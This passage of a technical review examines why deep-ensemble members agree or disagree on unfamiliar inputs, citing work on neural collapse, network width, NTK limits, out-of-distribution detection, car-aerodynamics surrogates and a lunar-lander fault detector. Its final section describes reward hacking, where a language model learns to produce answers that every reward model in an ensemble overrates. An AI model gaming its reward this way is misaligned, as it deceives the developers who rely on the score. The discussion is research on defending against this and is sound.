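$$f_m(x')\ge\gamma_m-\|w_m\|\,e_m.$$

All members then predict A as long as $\|w_m\|e_m$ is less than $\gamma_m$ for each of them, and they do so confidently if it is much less. Each member can match the new image to a different truck.

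If members collapse an input onto training inputs from different classes, the effect is the opposite, because confident predictions of different classes produce high mutual information. So confident agreement requires them to collapse it onto the same class. If five members each collapsed an image onto one of ten classes at random, they would all predict the same class only once in 10,000 cases. Agreement becomes common only if something the members share, such as an association between a colour and trucks, makes one class much more likely than the others.

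When a network is trained to convergence, it hardly matters which training example of a class an unfamiliar input resembles. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) summarises neural collapse, a finding by Papyan and colleagues. The feature vectors of each class converge to a single point, the $K$ class means spread out evenly as the corners of a simplex with $K-1$ dimensions, and the weights of the last layer line up with these means. If an unfamiliar input's features are close to those of one truck in the training set, they are therefore close to those of all the trucks.

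A network can show neural collapse, which concerns training inputs, without feature collapse, which concerns unfamiliar ones. Tight clusters leave most of the feature space empty, and an unfamiliar input that lands in the empty part should be easy to recognise. The evidence is mixed. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Haas and colleagues observed that representations close to neural collapse are worse at separating unfamiliar inputs, and that rescaling feature vectors to a fixed length partly fixes this. Liu and colleagues used the same geometry to build a detector that scores an input by how well its features line up with the weights of the predicted class and by the length of its feature vector. Such a detector works only where the features of unfamiliar inputs do not land near the class means.

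### Do members collapse the same inputs?

Every classifier has to ignore some changes to its input, such as a small shift in a truck's position. Jacobsen and colleagues call it excessive invariance when a network also ignores changes to the content that determines the class. If each ensemble member ignores different changes, then when one member maps an unfamiliar input onto familiar features, the others probably won't.

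Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, compared two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights, like two members of a deep ensemble. For each of 1,000 training images, they adjusted random pixels until the first network's last-layer features nearly matched those of the training image. They then gave both sets of images to the second network and measured how similar its features were for the two sets, on a scale where 1 means that the two sets of features have the same structure.

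The similarity was 0.61 or 0.56, depending on which network served as the reference. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the similarity between the two networks' features was 0.967. Networks that represent familiar images almost identically can therefore differ considerably in which unfamiliar images they confuse with familiar ones. The networks predicted the same class for 52% of the constructed images with one as the reference and 35% with the other, compared with 10% expected by chance for ten equally likely classes. If four other ensemble members each agreed with the reference independently with probability 0.52, all five would agree on about 7% of the images. The real figure is probably higher, because members that share an architecture and a training set don't err independently.

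Nanda and colleagues also searched for images that matched a training image in the first network but differed from it as much as possible in the second, and the similarity fell below 0.1. Some inputs therefore match a training image in one member but not in another, and the members would disagree on such inputs.

Adversarial training raised the similarity to about 0.94, and the two networks then predicted the same class for about 90% of the constructed images. This agreement is not necessarily a problem for ensembles whose members train on perturbed inputs. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that images constructed to match an adversarially trained set of networks look natural and closely resemble the original. Two networks may both classify such an image as a truck because it looks like a truck.

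Lukas and colleagues studied models with different architectures rather than different seeds. They built each image by matching its features to those of a reference image in one network after another, aiming for a match in all of them. Images matched to the late layers of a single network were mostly unrecognisable, which Feather and colleagues had earlier attributed to quirks of the individual network. Images matched to four convolutional networks were recognisable, which suggests that an input several convolutional networks all confuse with a bird usually looks at least partly like one. The same procedure with four ordinary vision transformers produced images that looked neither natural nor recognisable. If those images did match the reference closely in all four networks, then collapse shared by several members can include inputs that look like nothing in the training set.

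All of these images come from a search, so they show that such collapses are possible but not how often natural images cause them. The members' disagreement on SVHN gives indirect evidence of the frequency. For an ensemble of five VGG-16s trained on CIFAR-10, *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* reports an AUROC of 0.91 for mutual information, so a random SVHN image produced more disagreement than a random CIFAR-10 image 91% of the time. That could hardly happen if all five members collapsed most SVHN images onto the same class as one another, though they may do so for a minority. Nobody appears to have measured that minority directly, by finding the nearest training example in each member's feature space for every SVHN image and counting how often all five examples share a class.

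## Wider networks and the shrinking effect of the random seed

In experiments, ensembles of larger networks often disagree less than ensembles of smaller ones, even though a larger network can fit the same training data in more ways. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks with two hidden layers, varying the layer width and the number of training images. On MNIST, the mutual information on test images, which measures this disagreement, fell as the networks grew, whatever the size of the training set. On CIFAR-10, it collapsed for large networks trained on few images, where they had expected it to peak. Accuracy didn't drop for the larger networks.

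A small training set can also reduce disagreement. For ten ResNet-18s trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, mutual information, which measures disagreement, rose as the training set grew to about a thousand images, then fell as more were added, as it should. With the smallest training sets, mutual information was also similar for correct and incorrect predictions, so it was of little use for telling them apart.

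Some of the collapse with little data may come from the training schedule. Fellaji and Pennerath trained the fully connected networks for a fixed number of passes through the data, so at the same batch size a network trained on 500 images takes a hundredth as many steps as one trained on 50,000. Networks whose weights have barely changed since the start of training may give every class a similar probability, and so agree without being confident.

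The effect on detecting unfamiliar images depended on the dataset. For the MNIST networks, pictures of clothing had higher mutual information than digits at every network size, though the gap narrowed as the networks grew. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the AUROC for separating SVHN from CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5 for large networks trained on little data and for small networks trained on a lot of data. In both cases, the ensemble members disagreed less on SVHN's street numbers than on CIFAR-10 images. Large networks trained on many images detected SVHN well, so width alone doesn't prevent detection.

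### Ensembles of ensembles

Kirsch proposes an explanation that starts from a case where disagreement provably vanishes. If many networks are trained and divided into groups of $M$, the average prediction of each group estimates the expected prediction over all random seeds. By the law of large numbers, these averages converge to that expectation as $M$ grows, so the groups stop disagreeing even if the individual networks still differ.

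The total mutual information splits into two parts:

$$I_{\text{all networks}}=I_{\text{between groups}}+I_{\text{within groups}}$$

As $M$ grows, the disagreement within a group approaches the total, which leaves nothing between the groups. Suppose again that half of all members give class A a probability of 0.99 at some input, and the other half give it 0.01. With many groups, the split is as follows:

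| Networks per group | Mutual information between groups (nats) | Mutual information within groups (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.63 |

With 100 networks per group, nearly every group gives A a probability close to 0.5. Averaging networks that confidently disagree produces an uncertain prediction, which predictive entropy still detects.

Kirsch tested this by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, from 24 groups of one network to two groups of 12. (The networks are Wide-ResNet-28-1s according to the text and appendix, but ResNet-50s according to a figure caption.) As the groups grew, their mutual information on SVHN images concentrated on smaller values, and the AUROC slowly fell. The fall was modest, but Kirsch considers it large enough to separate the best detection methods from simple baselines.

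The number of groups also shrank in this experiment, which exaggerates the collapse. If the individual predictions have variance $\sigma^2$, the expected variance between $S$ groups of $M$ networks is $\frac{S-1}{S}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{M}$. This variance falls by a factor of 23 between the first grouping and the last. Averaging accounts for a factor of 12, and comparing two groups instead of 24 accounts for a factor of nearly 2.

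Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network behaves like an ensemble because its layers average over many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its members would agree for the same reason the groups do.

### Less disagreement, but a better ranking

To test the effect of width, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST. The narrowest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the widest had 128 times as many. Test accuracy stayed between 98.0% and 98.7%.

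| Width | Mean mutual information, digits (nats) | Mean mutual information, clothing (nats) | AUROC of mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| ×4 | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| ×32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

The mutual information on clothing halved, but it separated clothing from digits slightly better than before. AUROC depends only on how a score orders the images, so shrinking the scores doesn't change it if the order stays the same. Here the mutual information on digits fell more, by a factor of about four.

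A collapse in the level of uncertainty therefore doesn't affect someone who flags the 5% of images with the highest scores. But a fixed threshold carried over from a narrower network will miss more unfamiliar images, and error bars built from the disagreement will be too narrow. The predictions on clothing probably also became more confident, because the gap in mean predictive entropy between clothing and digits fell from 0.48 to 0.28 nats.

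The ranking did not hold for the CIFAR-10 networks trained on little data. Even with an AUROC of 0.848, many clothing images produce less disagreement than a typical digit.

### Recovering disagreement from one network

If a wide network contains an ensemble, it should be possible to separate the network into the ensemble's members. Kirsch took a single MNIST network at 64 times the base width and learned ten masks for it. Each mask keeps only some rows and columns of every weight matrix. The training objective rewarded masks that differed from one another and produced sub-networks that still fitted the training data. The ten sub-networks recovered most of the mutual information of an ensemble of ten separately trained networks of the same width.

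This shows that one wide network contains varied sub-networks that fit the data. It is weaker evidence that averaging over them causes the collapse, since the objective explicitly rewarded variety, and Kirsch says the result doesn't establish the mechanism. The extracted ensemble's predictive entropy was also worse at detecting clothing than the original network's softmax entropy.

For large image classifiers, Kirsch removed the final pooling step, which averages over regions of the image, and treated the predictions from different regions as ensemble members. Their disagreement was often better than the original network's entropy at identifying images to reject, but the results for calibration and for a vision transformer were mixed. The test images came from a new version of the ImageNet test set, so the experiment provides little evidence about images unlike the training data.

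### Do infinitely wide members become identical?

Kirsch also suggests a link to the theory of infinitely wide networks, and writes that at infinite width all ensemble members converge to the same function regardless of their starting weights. Whether this happens depends on how the network's output is scaled as its width grows.

Suppose an untrained network's output is a scaled sum over the $n$ units of a hidden layer, each of which contributes $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Dividing the sum by $\sqrt n$ gives the output a variance of 1 at every width, so the random starting function remains. Dividing it by $n$ gives a variance of $1/n$, which is 0.0001 for 10,000 units, so the random starting function vanishes as the layer widens.

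Dividing by $\sqrt n$ leads to the neural tangent kernel (NTK) limit. This is the kernel from the explanation of constant predictions, and it compares the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights $\theta$ at two inputs:

$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)^\top\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

Jacot and colleagues showed that as the width goes to infinity, this kernel becomes the same for every random start and stays constant during training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, used this to solve for the trained network. Let $X$ be the training inputs, $Y$ their labels and $f_0$ the function that the untrained network computes. With squared error and training to convergence,

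$$f_\infty(x)=\underbrace{\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}Y}_{\text{same for every member}}+\underbrace{f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X)}_{\text{depends on the seed}}$$

Training corrects the starting function at the training inputs, and the kernel determines how much of each correction carries over to other inputs. The second part is what remains uncorrected, which is zero at every training input but generally not elsewhere.

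With a single training input $x_1$, the variance is easy to calculate. Suppose the starting outputs at $x$ and $x_1$ each have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and let $q=\Theta(x,x_1)/\Theta(x_1,x_1)$ be the share of a correction at $x_1$ that carries over to $x$. The variance between members at $x$ is then

$$1+q^2-2q\rho.$$

At the training input, $q=\rho=1$ and the variance is zero. With $q=0.5$ and $\rho=0.6$, the variance is 0.65. At an input unrelated to $x_1$, $q=\rho=0$ and the members differ as much as they did before training.

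Ensemble members therefore don't become identical in the NTK limit. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) likewise describes the predictions of an infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks as a Gaussian distribution with non-zero covariance. Lee and colleagues found that the formula accurately described the variation across ensembles of finite networks.

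The earlier calculation, in which predictions approach the average label, holds only for the average over seeds. If the outputs before training have variance $k+\kappa$ at each input and covariance $k$ between any two inputs, the variance between members far from the training data approaches $\kappa$ as the number of training examples grows, so each member's prediction differs from the average label by a random offset.

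The disagreement between ensemble members may still be too small. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh show in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) that it doesn't match the spread of a Bayesian posterior, because each member's starting function lacks the variance that corresponds to the weights before the last layer. Adding a fixed random function with the missing variance to each member gives an exact posterior in the infinite-width limit. They prove that the resulting ensemble makes more conservative predictions than an ordinary one.

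Dividing by $n$ gives a different limit, in which the hidden units' weights move substantially, so the network learns new features. Lee and colleagues note that earlier work on networks with one hidden layer describes this limit with an equation for how the distribution of the weights evolves. The starting function vanishes, and every member starts from the same distribution. When training follows the exact gradient, the equation doesn't depend on the random seed, so all members learn the same function. This is consistent with the theorem by Morwani and colleagues on simple features, in which infinitely wide networks learn one function from every random start. For deeper networks, the outcome depends on how each layer is scaled.

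Kirsch's remark therefore holds in this second limit but not in the NTK limit. The second limit also fits the hypothesis of an ensemble inside each network better, because the network's output there is actually an average over units. The MNIST measurements look more like the NTK limit. Mutual information on clothing was 0.110, 0.114 and 0.110 nats at 32, 64 and 128 times the base width, so it seems to have levelled off well above zero.

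The comparison is only suggestive, because those networks were trained with cross-entropy, while the formula assumes squared error. With cross-entropy, a network that classifies every training example correctly can always lower its loss by scaling up its logits. In the linearised network, the learned part of the logits keeps growing while the starting function stays the same size. The members' probabilities can then converge while their logits still differ, as also happens far along a ray.

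### Two sources of randomness at the start

In a network of finite width, the random weights determine the kernel as well as the starting function. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, separate the two effects. For networks close to the NTK regime, with layers of width $h$, the variance between members is approximately

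$$V(x)\approx V_{\text{function}}(x)+V_{\text{kernel}}(x)+V_{\text{both}}(x)+\text{smaller terms}.$$

The first term comes from the random starting function and approaches the NTK variance as the width grows. The second comes from the random kernel and the third from the interaction of the two, and both shrink in proportion to $1/h$. The terms omitted here include a covariance term that shrinks at the same rate. If the starting function is subtracted from each member, only $V_{\text{kernel}}$ remains, and it disappears at infinite width. For these centred members, Kirsch's remark holds even in the NTK limit.

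The two kinds of randomness produce high variance on different inputs. In a two-dimensional regression problem, the variance from the starting function depended on an input's distance from the training points, while the variance from the kernel depended on its angle to them.

Kobayashi and colleagues then removed one source at a time from normally trained networks. To remove the starting function, they subtracted each network's untrained output. To remove the kernel's randomness, they started all members from the same weights, subtracted the shared starting function, and added the output of a different untrained network to each. The table gives the AUROC of the members' variance for networks trained on the full MNIST or CIFAR-10 training set:

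| Training set and unfamiliar images | Ordinary ensemble | Without random starting function | Without random kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clothing | 0.974 | 0.924 | 0.988 |
| MNIST, handwritten letters | 0.930 | 0.873 | 0.943 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.557 | 0.554 | 0.455 |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN scenes | 0.884 | 0.791 | 0.864 |

Removing the random kernel helped on MNIST and hurt on CIFAR-10. In a much stronger network, a Wide-ResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10, removing the starting function improved detection on most of the unfamiliar datasets, though by a lenient criterion of $p<0.2$. Kobayashi and colleagues don't claim that their theory covers such networks. Still, less variance sometimes gave a better ranking, as in the MNIST width experiment. The theory alone isn't enough to choose which source of variance to remove for a new dataset.

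### Graph networks whose members agree at any width

Ensemble members can agree even when the networks are narrow. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* covers eight graph datasets. On one of them, CiteSeer, the network had only 20 hidden units per layer, yet a single network and an ensemble of five had the same average negative log-likelihood, 0.929.

Across the main classification datasets, an ensemble raised the likelihood of the correct labels by less than 1% over a single network, compared with about 20% in typical computer vision results. For regression the gain was typically about 5%, with a maximum of 14%. Most of the regression gain came from averaging the predicted means. On two of the three main regression datasets, replacing the ensemble's variance with that of one randomly chosen member made almost no difference.

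Mutual information, divided by its maximum of $\ln K$, rarely exceeded 0.1. That alone doesn't show a failure, because Kirsch's narrowest MNIST networks averaged 0.099 on images of clothing by the same measure and still detected them fairly well. The tests under distribution shift are better evidence. When the test nodes came from more tightly connected parts of the graph than the training nodes, the share of variance explained on one regression dataset fell from 0.60 to 0.36, but the ensemble's likelihood gain stayed below 3%.

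A network built by averaging the members' weights generally predicted worse than a single member, which supports the claim that the members' weights differ even though their predictions are nearly the same.

The proposed cause is that message passing makes the predictions of neighbouring nodes similar. All members match the labels at the training nodes, so their deviations from the ensemble mean are close to zero there. If predictions also change little from node to node, the deviations can't become large a few steps away. For members that fit the training labels exactly, the total variance over all nodes satisfies

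$$V_{\text{total}}\le\frac{\rho-\mathcal E_{\min}}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\rho$ bounds the expected sum of squared differences between neighbouring predictions, and $\mathcal E_{\min}$ is the smallest such sum for predictions that fit the labels. The number $\lambda$ is small when some unlabelled nodes are poorly connected to the labelled ones.

Suppose three nodes lie in a row, with labels 0 and 2 at the ends. The smoothest fit gives the middle node the value 1, so $\mathcal E_{\min}=1^2+1^2=2$. If $\rho=2.5$ and $\lambda=2$, the variance at the middle node is at most $(2.5-2)/2=0.25$. With nine unlabelled nodes between the ends and the same difference $\rho-\mathcal E_{\min}=0.5$, $\lambda$ falls to 0.098 and the bound on the total variance rises to 5.1, an average of 0.57 per unlabelled node.

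The bound applies only to predictions for individual nodes, so it doesn't explain the agreement on molecules. It also doesn't guarantee that message passing keeps $\rho$ small, because that depends on the trained weights. Its main prediction is that disagreement can be larger where neighbouring nodes have different labels. Chameleon, a network of web pages with this property, had the largest likelihood gain of all the datasets.

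## What ensembles do on shifted and unfamiliar data

Deep ensembles have a good record on data unlike their training set, despite the mechanisms that can make their members agree. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) did much to establish this record in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, which compared ensembles with other uncertainty methods on images, text and advertising data as the test data became less like the training data. Ensembles did best on most measures, but their uncertainty estimates, like those of every other method, got worse as the shift grew.

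### Averaging improves detection

Later work on larger datasets also favours ensembles. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five DenseNet-121 classifiers on ImageNet from different seeds and tested how well published detection scores separate ImageNet pictures from those in four other collections. The table gives the false positive rate for the nature photographs of iNaturalist, which is the share of them that are classified as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of ImageNet pictures.

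| Score | Average of five single networks | Range across the five | Four networks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 58.4% | 55.7–61.0% | 53.4% |
| Energy, computed from all the logits | 55.3% | 52.9–60.9% | 49.2% |
| RankFeat, which first removes the strongest component of the features | 63.1% | 46.6–84.7% | 40.9% |

Extra parameters don't fully explain the gain. Three DenseNet-121s have fewer parameters in total (23.9 million) than a single ResNet-50 (25.6 million), yet with the energy score they failed to flag 49.7% of the iNaturalist photographs as unfamiliar, compared with 57.1% for the ResNet-50. But with GradNorm, a score based on the size of gradients, the single ResNet-50 generally did better.

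Fang and colleagues average the members' logits or features and compute one score from the result, so none of these gains comes from measuring disagreement. About half of the photographs still pass as familiar under the energy score, but the members may not agree on them confidently. The networks classify only about 74% of ImageNet's own test images correctly, so many familiar images probably get low confidence too, which would make the threshold low.

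### Disagreement at equal member uncertainty

The usual explanation for the good record is the claim that members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this explanation by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. They define the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ as

$$U(p)=1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(k)^2,$$

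which is zero when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. For an ensemble,

$$U(\bar p)=V(x)+\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}U(p_m),$$

where $V$ is the variance of the members' probabilities from the start of this report. An ensemble's uncertainty can therefore rise because the members disagree more or because each of them is less sure.

In the earlier two-class example, three members that all give A a probability of 0.99 have the same average uncertainty, 0.02, as three that give it 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01. The two ensembles differ only in variance. If unfamiliarity made members disagree, then among inputs with the same average uncertainty, such disagreement would be more common on shifted data than on familiar data.

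Abe and colleagues trained ensembles of five for ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The shifted test sets were of three kinds:

- new images collected by the original procedure (CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2)
- images of the CIFAR-10 classes taken from ImageNet (CINIC-10)
- the original test images with blur, fog, noise and other corruptions

For every test image, they computed the variance and the members' average uncertainty. They then fitted a smooth curve predicting the variance from the average uncertainty, once on the familiar images and once on the shifted ones, and measured how much larger the area under the shifted curve was. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, they pooled the two sets, shuffled which images counted as shifted, and refitted the curves, repeating this 100 times.

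Without the control, the members disagreed more on shifted images, as earlier work had found, but with it the two curves nearly coincided. The areas differed by about 1% in the paper's main examples, and the difference was not statistically significant in many other comparisons. Exceptions, such as a DenseNet-169 ensemble on CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest Gaussian noise, didn't recur consistently across models or datasets.

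Disagreement between members can rise on shifted data even if it stays the same at every level of member uncertainty. Suppose, for example, that the variance between members' predictions averages 0.005 on easy images, where each member is sure, and 0.1 on hard ones. If 10% of familiar images are hard, the average variance is 0.0145. If 40% of shifted images are hard, it is 0.043, about three times as much. This increase comes entirely from the larger share of hard images, which would also raise each member's own average uncertainty.

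So the members' disagreement added little information about these shifts beyond what their own uncertainty already contained. When the members are individually sure about a shifted image, they agree about as closely as they do on a familiar image they are equally sure about. But their answers are wrong more often on shifted images. An ensemble of VGG-11 networks classified 93.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 67.9% of CINIC-10 images. These accuracies don't give the rate of confident errors, because many of the extra errors may occur where the members are unsure.

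Abe and colleagues checked that the test can detect a real difference by applying it to a Gaussian process on a toy regression problem, with 25 training points between 0 and 5. The process had a much higher variance between −5 and 0 than near the data, even at equal noise levels. They conclude that ensemble members shouldn't be treated as true samples from a Bayesian posterior. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ensembles, because the toy test points lie in a region with no training data, while CIFAR-10.1 contains the same kinds of pictures as CIFAR-10.

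The test's area measure adds up signed differences, so more disagreement where members are confident could cancel against less disagreement where they are unsure. A nonsignificant difference also doesn't prove that the curves are equal, though the measured differences are small. More important for this subject, every shifted dataset has the same classes as the training data, so none of the tests resembles showing letters to a digit classifier, where no answer is right. The ensemble of VGG-16s usually disagreed more on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, which shows that disagreement can be a strong signal on foreign images, although that comparison didn't control for the members' own uncertainty.

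### What a larger single network reproduces

If disagreement isn't a separate warning, one better network might provide the same benefits as an ensemble. Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with a single WideResNet-18-4 whose accuracy was nearly identical, at 94.3% on CIFAR-10 and about 86% on CIFAR-10.1. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the large network each improved on the Brier score of one ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the familiar CIFAR-10 images and 0.76 on the shifted CIFAR-10.1 images. They were as similar as the improvements of two ensembles, or of two large networks, matched for performance.

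The variance is an ensemble's gain over its average member on the Brier score, so the correlation suggests that members disagree mostly on inputs where a larger network would also do better. This is useful, but disagreement doesn't identify the inputs that every network of this kind would get wrong.

A single network's accuracy on a shifted dataset can be predicted closely from its accuracy on the familiar one. Abe and colleagues also tested hundreds of ensembles and found that they followed the same trend. From ImageNet to ImageNetV2, the fitted slope was 0.105 for single models and 0.101 for ensembles, and the trend explained over 99% of the variation in both. Combining different architectures didn't raise ensembles above the trend. Ensembles did somewhat better on one measure of calibration on CIFAR-10.1. The paper's trend statistics for CINIC-10 and CIFAR-10.1 are identical to the last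 digit, so one of these two sets is probably a copying error, but the ImageNet figures are separate.

Fang and colleagues' ResNet-50 result doesn't contradict this, because they matched the number of parameters, while Abe and colleagues matched performance. An ensemble can be the most efficient way to reach a given performance without having any special response to unfamiliar data. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a model.

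### How often members share a mistake

Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, compared networks trained from different seeds with networks from a single basin. To get the single-basin networks, they started two copies from the same weights, trained them on separate halves of CIFAR-10, and interpolated between the results. They recorded how often two networks were both wrong with the same answer and how often both were wrong with different answers. The last column is calculated from these two rates.

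| Networks | Both wrong, same answer | Both wrong, different answers | Share of joint errors with the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-22, different seeds | 10.5% | 8.1% | 56% |
| ResNet-22, one basin | 19.7% | 4.5% | 81% |
| VGG-11, different seeds | 11.2% | 7.6% | 60% |
| VGG-11, one basin | 19.6% | 4.3% | 82% |
| Fully connected, different seeds | 18.5% | 20.6% | 47% |
| Fully connected, one basin | 24.5% | 16.5% | 60% |

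If two networks that misclassified the same image had picked among the nine wrong classes at random, they would have chosen the same one 11% of the time. Separately seeded networks did so about half of the time or more. Shared features would produce this agreement, but some images are also easy to mistake for one particular class. Averaging separately seeded ResNet-22s still gave a test accuracy of 78.2%, compared with 72.2% for networks from one basin.

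These rates include shared errors at any confidence, so they are an upper limit on how often a pair shares a confident error. All five members can make the same error only if every pair shares it, so the rate of unanimous errors can't exceed the average pair's rate and is probably well below it. The test images come from CIFAR-10, and the data shift in the study's title is between the two halves of the training data. The rate could be higher or lower on less familiar images. Nobody in these studies counted how often all members of an ensemble give the same wrong class a probability above a threshold such as 0.99, which is the figure users would most want.

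### Different members, different blind spots

Fang and colleagues' RankFeat results give some evidence about distance inside the network, because the RankFeat score depends on the features. The five DenseNets had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, between 74.3% and 74.5%, but the share of iNaturalist photographs that passed as familiar under RankFeat ranged from 46.6% to 84.7%. The best and worst networks must therefore have disagreed on at least 38% of the photographs. When the score is the largest softmax probability, the rates differ by only 5 percentage points, so disagreement is guaranteed on only 5% of the photographs.

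The contrast was similar for three vision transformers trained from different seeds. Their false positive rates on images of textures ranged from 52.4% to 68.1% with RankFeat, but only from 61.1% to 61.9% with the softmax probability.

This fits the finding that two networks trained from different seeds often confuse different constructed images with familiar ones, though the images here are ordinary photographs. Whether an unfamiliar photograph has features like those of the training data seems to depend a lot on the seed, which should make it rarer for all members to map it onto the same class. The evidence is indirect, because networks with equal rates could still differ on individual photographs, and the score itself could be unstable. A detector that uses only predictions also misses much of this variation.

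### Error bars on car bodies and molecules

Users of regression ensembles often need error bars as well as a warning about unfamiliar inputs. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* tests five networks that replace aerodynamic simulations of cars. The networks predict pressure and friction over a car's surface and were trained only on fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail. The test sets contain 100 unseen fastbacks, 100 notchbacks (saloons with a separate boot) and 100 estate cars.

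The ensemble members' spread, averaged over each car's surface, barely separated notchbacks from fastbacks, with an AUROC of 0.56 and a confidence interval that includes chance. It separated estate cars better, with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.72 for a single network with a Gaussian process output and 0.65 for dropout.

The failure on notchbacks did little harm, because the ensemble's pressure error was only 4% higher on them than on fastbacks. The estate cars are more worrying because their pressure error was 35% higher, while the spread between members rose by only 11%. A user would see that the cars were unusual but would underestimate how wrong the predictions were.

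The raw spread was also too small on familiar cars. Intervals meant to contain 95% of the true values contained 68%. Multiplying the spread by constants of about 2.6 to 3.4, fitted on separate fastbacks, brought coverage to about 95% on all three body styles. This coverage is better than the pressure figures suggest because it combines pressure and friction. A constant multiplier cannot correct a spread that grows more slowly than the error.

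For drag, which engineers usually care about most, the ensemble's average relative error on estate cars was 9.9%, compared with 9.7% for its first member alone. Averaging cancels only the errors that members don't share, so the members probably shared much of this error, unless the first was unusually good.

Treating the errors at different points on the surface as independent gave a drag uncertainty 15 to 22 times smaller than computing drag separately from each member and comparing the results, because each member tends to be too high or too low over large areas at once. Even the larger estimates didn't reliably identify the cars with the largest drag errors. The study ran the ensemble on only one of its three datasets, and with five members the estimated spread is uncertain by roughly 35%.

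Chemists use ensembles in a similar way for interatomic potentials, networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. A simulation moves the atoms according to the predicted forces, so an error can lead to arrangements even less like the training data. Kahle and Zipoli (2022), in *Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, compared predicted uncertainty with actual errors on unfamiliar arrangements in four case studies. The ensembles were often overconfident and needed separate calibration for each system and architecture.

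### A lander whose engines change

An agent can meet a situation that looks ordinary but behaves differently. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing controlled by a trained network, and introduced nine kinds of fault partway through the flight. One detector used several networks to predict the lander's next state from its current state and action, and raised an alarm when their predictions disagreed. Each network was trained on its own resample of the data, a slight departure from the standard deep ensemble.

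Disagreement tended to be higher late in a flight than early on, even when there was no fault. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each step after a fault with the same step of a fault-free flight, so that this difference would not count as detection.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of faulty steps | Mean delay of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between predictions | 0.720 | 64% | 132 steps |
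| Error of an ensemble's predictions | 0.874 | 38% | 272 steps |

Disagreement ranked fourth of the eight detectors on AUROC. Its false alarm rate ranged from 6% to 94% depending on the fault, compared with about 95% for a useless detector.

The detector in the second row also uses an ensemble, but it measures the distance between the next state, once observed, and the closest prediction. This difference matters when a fault changes the dynamics. Suppose the main engine starts pushing much harder than before. The lander's position, speed and chosen action are all still familiar, so every member accurately predicts where the lander would have gone with the old engine, and they agree on the wrong next state. The prediction error shows the fault one step later, whereas disagreement can rise only after that, if the fault carries the lander into unfamiliar states.

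The error-based detector wasn't better in every respect. Mittag and colleagues set its alarm threshold at the highest score seen on separate fault-free data, so the alarm often came very late in the 334 steps after the fault, or not at all. The detector also performed poorly when the fault changed only what the main engine did (AUROC 0.64). The experiment used one simulator and one trained agent, with 20 flights per fault, so the ranking of detectors may not hold in other settings.

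### Reward models under optimisation

Shared errors matter more when an optimisation process searches for them. Developers often train language models to maximise the score from a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. The language model can learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates, a problem called reward hacking. Developers may therefore train several reward models and use the average or lowest of their scores, hoping that the models will not all overrate the same answer.

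Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models that did equally well on familiar data gave quite different rewards to the answers of a language model trained against them. Ensembles beat single reward models, and ensembles whose members differed in their pretraining seeds did better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. But some reward hacking remained, because all the members made similar errors. These results may not hold for the much larger reward models in use today.

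A low rate of shared errors gives little protection when a procedure searches for the highest score. Suppose every member overrates the same one in 10,000 candidate answers. Someone who reads a few random answers will almost never see one of these. But a procedure that generates 10,000 candidates and keeps the one with the highest reward has a 63% chance of including at least one ($1-0.9999^{10{,}000}\approx0.63$), and it will tend to choose it. Taking the lowest of the members' scores removes the answers that only some members overrate but leaves those that all of them overrate. An engineer who uses an ensemble to search for the car body with the least drag has the same problem, because the search favours shapes whose drag all the members underestimate.

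### The cases by kind of distance

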